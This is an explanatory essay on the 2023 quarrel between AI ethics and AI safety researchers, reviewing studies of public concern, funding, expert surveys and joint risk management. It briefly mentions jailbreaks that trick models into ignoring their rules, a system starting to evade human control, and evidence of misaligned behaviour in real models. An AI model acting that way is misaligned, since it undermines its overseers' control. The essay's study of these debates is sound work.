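Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped collect signatures for the extinction statement, argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the quarrel rested on a false choice because present and future harms have common causes. One is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended. Another is that companies compete to release products quickly and are seldom held accountable for the results.

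They give the example of an American health system that used an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most. It estimated need from past spending. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm underestimated how much care those patients needed. An ethics researcher would call this discrimination. It also fits the definition of misalignment, since the system pursued an aim its developers did not intend. The same failure can therefore appear on both sides' lists of risks under different names.

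Brauner and Chan also based their concern on the next few decades rather than on distant generations. They cited Hinton's expectation that AI would broadly surpass human cognitive abilities in five to 20 years, and commented that "Twenty years is short". Climate policy regularly looks that far ahead, and governments would need much of that time to agree on global rules. Most people alive in 2023 will still be alive in 2043, so someone with a person-affecting view could accept this argument. It does not depend on longtermism, although the charge of longtermism is accurate for some people in AI safety.

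Some researchers have worked across both fields. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh signed the extinction statement and later co-wrote a study of how the two fields could cooperate. In 2020, Prunkl and Whittlestone had already questioned the division into near-term and long-term issues.

### What headlines about extinction do to public concern

The main accusation against the safety researchers was that they distracted people from present harms. This is partly a claim about psychology. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second had 1,500 from the United States and 1,500 from Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

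Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

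The table compares people who read about existential risk with the control group. The last column accounts for the large number of hypotheses the researchers tested, which makes some chance findings likely.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference from control group | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
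| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |

Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. Only the second experiment supports the distraction argument, because worry about immediate harms fell by 0.42 points. The fall did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants, each of whom rated every type of outcome instead of one chosen at random. Judging from the published p-value, the true effect in the third experiment probably lies between about −0.2 and +0.4, so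 a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely.

In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and considered immediate harms more likely. But the likelihood question covered only the next ten years. A participant who expected an AI catastrophe in 2050 should have rated it unlikely, so the likelihood comparison partly reflects the horizon Hoes and Gilardi chose.

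The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which reading about one danger makes people care less about another. But they don't measure competition for scarce resources such as time. A participant can give both kinds of risk a score of 9, while a parliamentary committee with limited time may have to choose between examining extinction and examining biased welfare software. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than years of news coverage. The first two experiments also included rankings, which force people to choose, but the published test relies on the separate ratings.

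### Funding and policy

There is much less evidence on whether concern about extinction takes money or political effort away from work on present harms. Reuters reported that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. But if the foundation had not been interested in future AI, it might have given its money to space travel or pandemic prevention rather than to research on discrimination.

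Counts of research papers provide an indirect check on whether safety research crowds out ethics research. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) counted 2,959 papers purely on ethics, 2,874 purely on safety and 609 on both at 12 major conferences from 2020 to 2025. Safety research had evidently not driven ethics research out of these conferences, though ethics research might have grown faster without the competition.

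Roytburg and Miller argue that international reports on AI safety have concentrated on technical control and existential risk and largely neglected bias, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics does not address long-term catastrophe. These gaps could reflect distraction or a division of labour between organisations.

The British government has worked on both present harms and more extreme risks. To show that work on extreme risks set back work on present harms, someone would have to find a programme on fraud or discrimination that lost money or staff as a result. The argument that extreme risks distract from present harms remains plausible for budgets and legislation, but it is largely untested.

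### What speakers and experts disagree about

If time horizon were the main cause of the dispute, people who dismiss existential risk would often say that it is too far away. *Why They Disagree* used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, and the reasoning for each, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of these conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk.

Arguments about distance account for 12 of the 101 optimistic chains of reasoning in the study's catalogue. Ten of them, the largest single group on the optimistic side, rest on the claim that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and only two on the claim that AI risk is less urgent because it is distant. In five other chains, the claim is that threats such as climate change and nuclear weapons deserve attention first.

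These arguments differ, however. The ten speakers disputed the forecast, and most could presumably accept that superintelligence would deserve priority if it were close. The other two also argued that people should leave a distant danger to later generations, who will be better placed to deal with it.

The study also compared pairs of optimists and pessimists with contradictory conclusions and traced each contradiction to its source. About 40% of the underlying disagreements were about causes and effects, such as whether a distributed group of well-behaved AI systems could contain a dangerous one. Another 26% were about forecasts and 11% about values. A dispute over how much future generations matter would count as a disagreement about values, so it probably didn't divide most of these speakers. However, speakers often leave their values unstated, so the language models had to infer many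 of them.

These speakers don't match the two sides of the 2023 quarrel well, since an ethics researcher who fears mass surveillance is hardly an optimist about AI. The complaint that talk of superintelligence hides present harms appears in four optimistic chains and one pessimistic chain in the study's catalogue.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contacted 1,090 people and received 111 replies, mostly from academics in machine learning. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". The table shows the four statements on which safety researchers and academics differed most.

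| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 1.70 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 1.64 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 1.32 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 1.17 |

The groups therefore disagree considerably about timing, but slightly more about whether AI can be switched off. Field describes two clusters of belief, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Safety researchers made up only 9% of the survey sample, or about ten people, and all nine of their average scores are consistent with just seven responses. The academics were not AI ethics specialists, so the survey shows why technical experts disagree, but ethics researchers may disagree for different reasons.

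Distance probably doesn't settle the matter, even for those who mention it. While 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both. They may have been thinking of catastrophes caused by AI less capable than AGI, such as a cyberattack on a power grid.

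### Two literatures that mostly ignore each other

The quarrel looks very different in academic papers. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety from journals, conferences, laboratories and individual researchers. They used a language model to score how much each paper engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two fields' ideas.

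They classified 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, meaning they had little or nothing of substance to say about the other field. Only 32 papers, under 1%, openly rejected the other side's approach: 26 from ethics (1.48% of the ethics papers) and six from safety (0.34% of the safety papers). Another 59 tried to connect the two fields' problems. Most researchers seem to have continued their own work while a small number argued in public.

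The scores are somewhat uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh rated 272 papers themselves, their ratings at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their ratings, so the final agreement isn't fully independent. The sample also excluded social media and forums, where much of the quarrel took place.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide as "often a proxy" for the tension between present harms and long-term risks. They suggest this in a list of questions for future research and did not measure it, but some of their data support it. Only safety papers described what the world might be like after AGI, and ethics papers focused far more on AI's current effects on workers and the environment.

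Much safety research is about systems people use today. Safety researchers study jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, and the mistakes models make on unfamiliar data. Researchers in both fields also study why models give the answers they do, whether standard tests measure what they are meant to, and how criminals misuse AI. A researcher with a two-year horizon could find plenty to do in either field.

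Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations among authors with at least two papers were within the same field. Only 16.9% of possible pairs of safety and ethics researchers were connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were shuffled at random.

The separation is real but less extreme than the first figure suggests. By the keyword method, 51% of these authors had a mixed record. The most connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields. This is little evidence that the connection is unusually fragile, because the figure was still 53% with shuffled labels, and most academic networks depend heavily on a few prolific people.

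### Evidence, probability, justice and trust

Many phrases in the 2023 documents that seem to be about time are at least partly about evidence. Calling a harm "hypothetical" or "science fiction" is a complaint that nobody has observed it. Prunkl and Whittlestone treat certainty as separate from time for this reason, and climate change shows that a distant harm can be well supported by evidence. Many people support action against warming in 2100 because scientists understand the mechanism and can already measure the early effects. Someone who takes that danger seriously but dismisses an AI catastrophe in 2040 is not judging mainly by how far away the harm is.

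If this explanation is right, we would also expect people who demanded evidence to take misalignment more seriously as evidence of misaligned behaviour in real systems accumulates, even if their time horizons stay just as short. The UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 is evidence of that kind, though a sceptic could reasonably want much more.

Two people with the same horizon and the same values can also disagree because they estimate probabilities differently. In the invented example with three harms, lowering the chance of a misalignment catastrophe from 5% to 1% was enough to put near-term harms first over 30 years. Real estimates differ far more, as the forecasts for 2100 in Rosenberg and colleagues' study showed.

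Roytburg and Miller suggest instead that the two groups disagree because safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control and ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. If a welfare agency uses AI to detect fraud, for example, control requires checking that the system does what its designers intended, while justice also requires asking who chose those intentions and whether the people under investigation had any say. A system that works exactly as intended could still be unjust if the agency wanted to harass poor families.

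This difference often accompanies a difference in time horizon. Extinction would affect everyone, so who bears the harm matters less, while present harms fall heavily on particular groups. But someone concerned with justice may look centuries ahead at lasting inequality, and someone concerned with control may be trying to stop a chatbot from leaking passwords this week. Both sides worry about the concentration of power. Gebru and colleagues listed it among ongoing harms, and researchers who study lock-in fear that it could become permanent.

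Some of the anger comes from distrust of AI companies rather than from differences over dates. Gebru and colleagues wanted the companies to document their training data and answer for what their products do. They thought talk of powerful digital minds shifted responsibility from the builders to the machines. When the heads of those companies signed a warning about extinction, critics saw an attempt to shape regulation in the companies' favour. Brauner and Chan replied that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. That answers the charge that the statement was an industry ploy, but the companies may still have had that motive.

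The two sides would still disagree even if they shared a forecast. If both expected superhuman AI to arrive in 2030, some safety researchers might want a few carefully supervised companies to build it, because that would make the technology easier to control. Critics who distrust those companies would see that plan as the danger.

Separate professional networks probably help sustain the disagreement. Researchers who attend different conferences rarely have to answer each other's arguments, and may know the other side mainly through its most provocative statements. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. Their data can't establish this, because people also choose collaborators who share their interests, so the separate networks could be a result of disagreements about evidence or time horizon as well as a cause.

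No study has compared all these explanations. Among those that involve time, disagreement over the arrival date has the best support, because it appears in the 2023 documents, on the podcast and in Field's survey. There is much less evidence that most participants disagree about how much weight to give distant generations, even though longtermism is prominent in the accusations.

### Choosing a horizon to fit a priority

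People may also decide which risk matters most and then adopt a time horizon that supports the choice. A researcher who has spent ten years on biased algorithms has a reason to consider AGI distant, and one whose grants depend on extinction risk has a reason to consider it close. Neither has to be dishonest, because most people examine a forecast less critically when it confirms the value of their work.

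Field's survey results fit this possibility. The belief that AGI is too far away to worry about correlates strongly with other beliefs in the survey. People might hold those other beliefs because they expect AGI to be distant, or they might say it is distant because they are not worried about it.

An experiment could help to show whether experts' time horizons cause their priorities or justify them. Researchers could tell one group of experts to assume that superhuman AI will arrive in 2030 and another to assume 2080, then ask both to divide a budget between present and future risks. If the budgets hardly differed, the horizon would look more like a justification than a cause. Hoes and Gilardi did not test this, because they varied the subject of the headlines and kept the ten-year window fixed, but their method would be easy to adapt.

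Changes in published forecasts provide a rougher test. Between 2023 and late 2026, some prominent forecasters moved their dates for very advanced AI to within a year or two. People who said in 2023 that such AI was too distant to prioritize should have changed their priorities if they found those forecasts convincing. Narayanan now pays much more attention to AI that improves itself, but he still expects gradual change. One person's record proves little, but it suggests that the time horizon has some influence on priorities without fully determining them.

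### Proposals for handling both kinds of risk

Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher have proposed using ordinary risk management for both short-term and long-term AI risks. An organisation would estimate how likely and harmful each risk is, then decide what to do about it. AlgorithmWatch, which focuses on the present effects of automated systems, also said in 2025 that long-term risks are real.

Sætra and Danaher's proposal to use ordinary risk management would put both kinds of risk in one process. But an organisation that followed it would still have to choose an occurrence window and a consequence horizon, and those choices could determine which risks it prioritised.

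Another approach is to find measures that help with both current and future risks. Brauner and Chan suggest four: public oversight of the computing power and data that companies use, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more money for research on safety and social effects. Audits have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and they could detect a system that was starting to evade human control. Lazar and colleagues opposed the extinction statement, but they likewise wanted institutions that reduce existing risks and can respond to new ones. They also wanted to ask whether a democratic majority supports building "god-like AI" at all, which would give the public a say well before any catastrophe.

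Roytburg and Miller propose tests that require a model to resist jailbreaks and treat different groups fairly at the same time, which would expose conflicts that separate tests miss. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. A safety team that measured only toxicity could therefore make a chatbot politer without noticing that it had become worse for some users.

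Shared measures will not settle every dispute. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately set aside goals that may be incompatible, and the two camps could have such goals when it comes to releasing powerful models for anyone to download. Safety researchers often worry that criminals will misuse these models and that nobody can withdraw them afterwards. Many ethics researchers worry more that keeping the models closed would leave a few companies in control. Either harm could begin this year and last for decades, so a government that had chosen a time horizon would still have to decide which harm it feared more.
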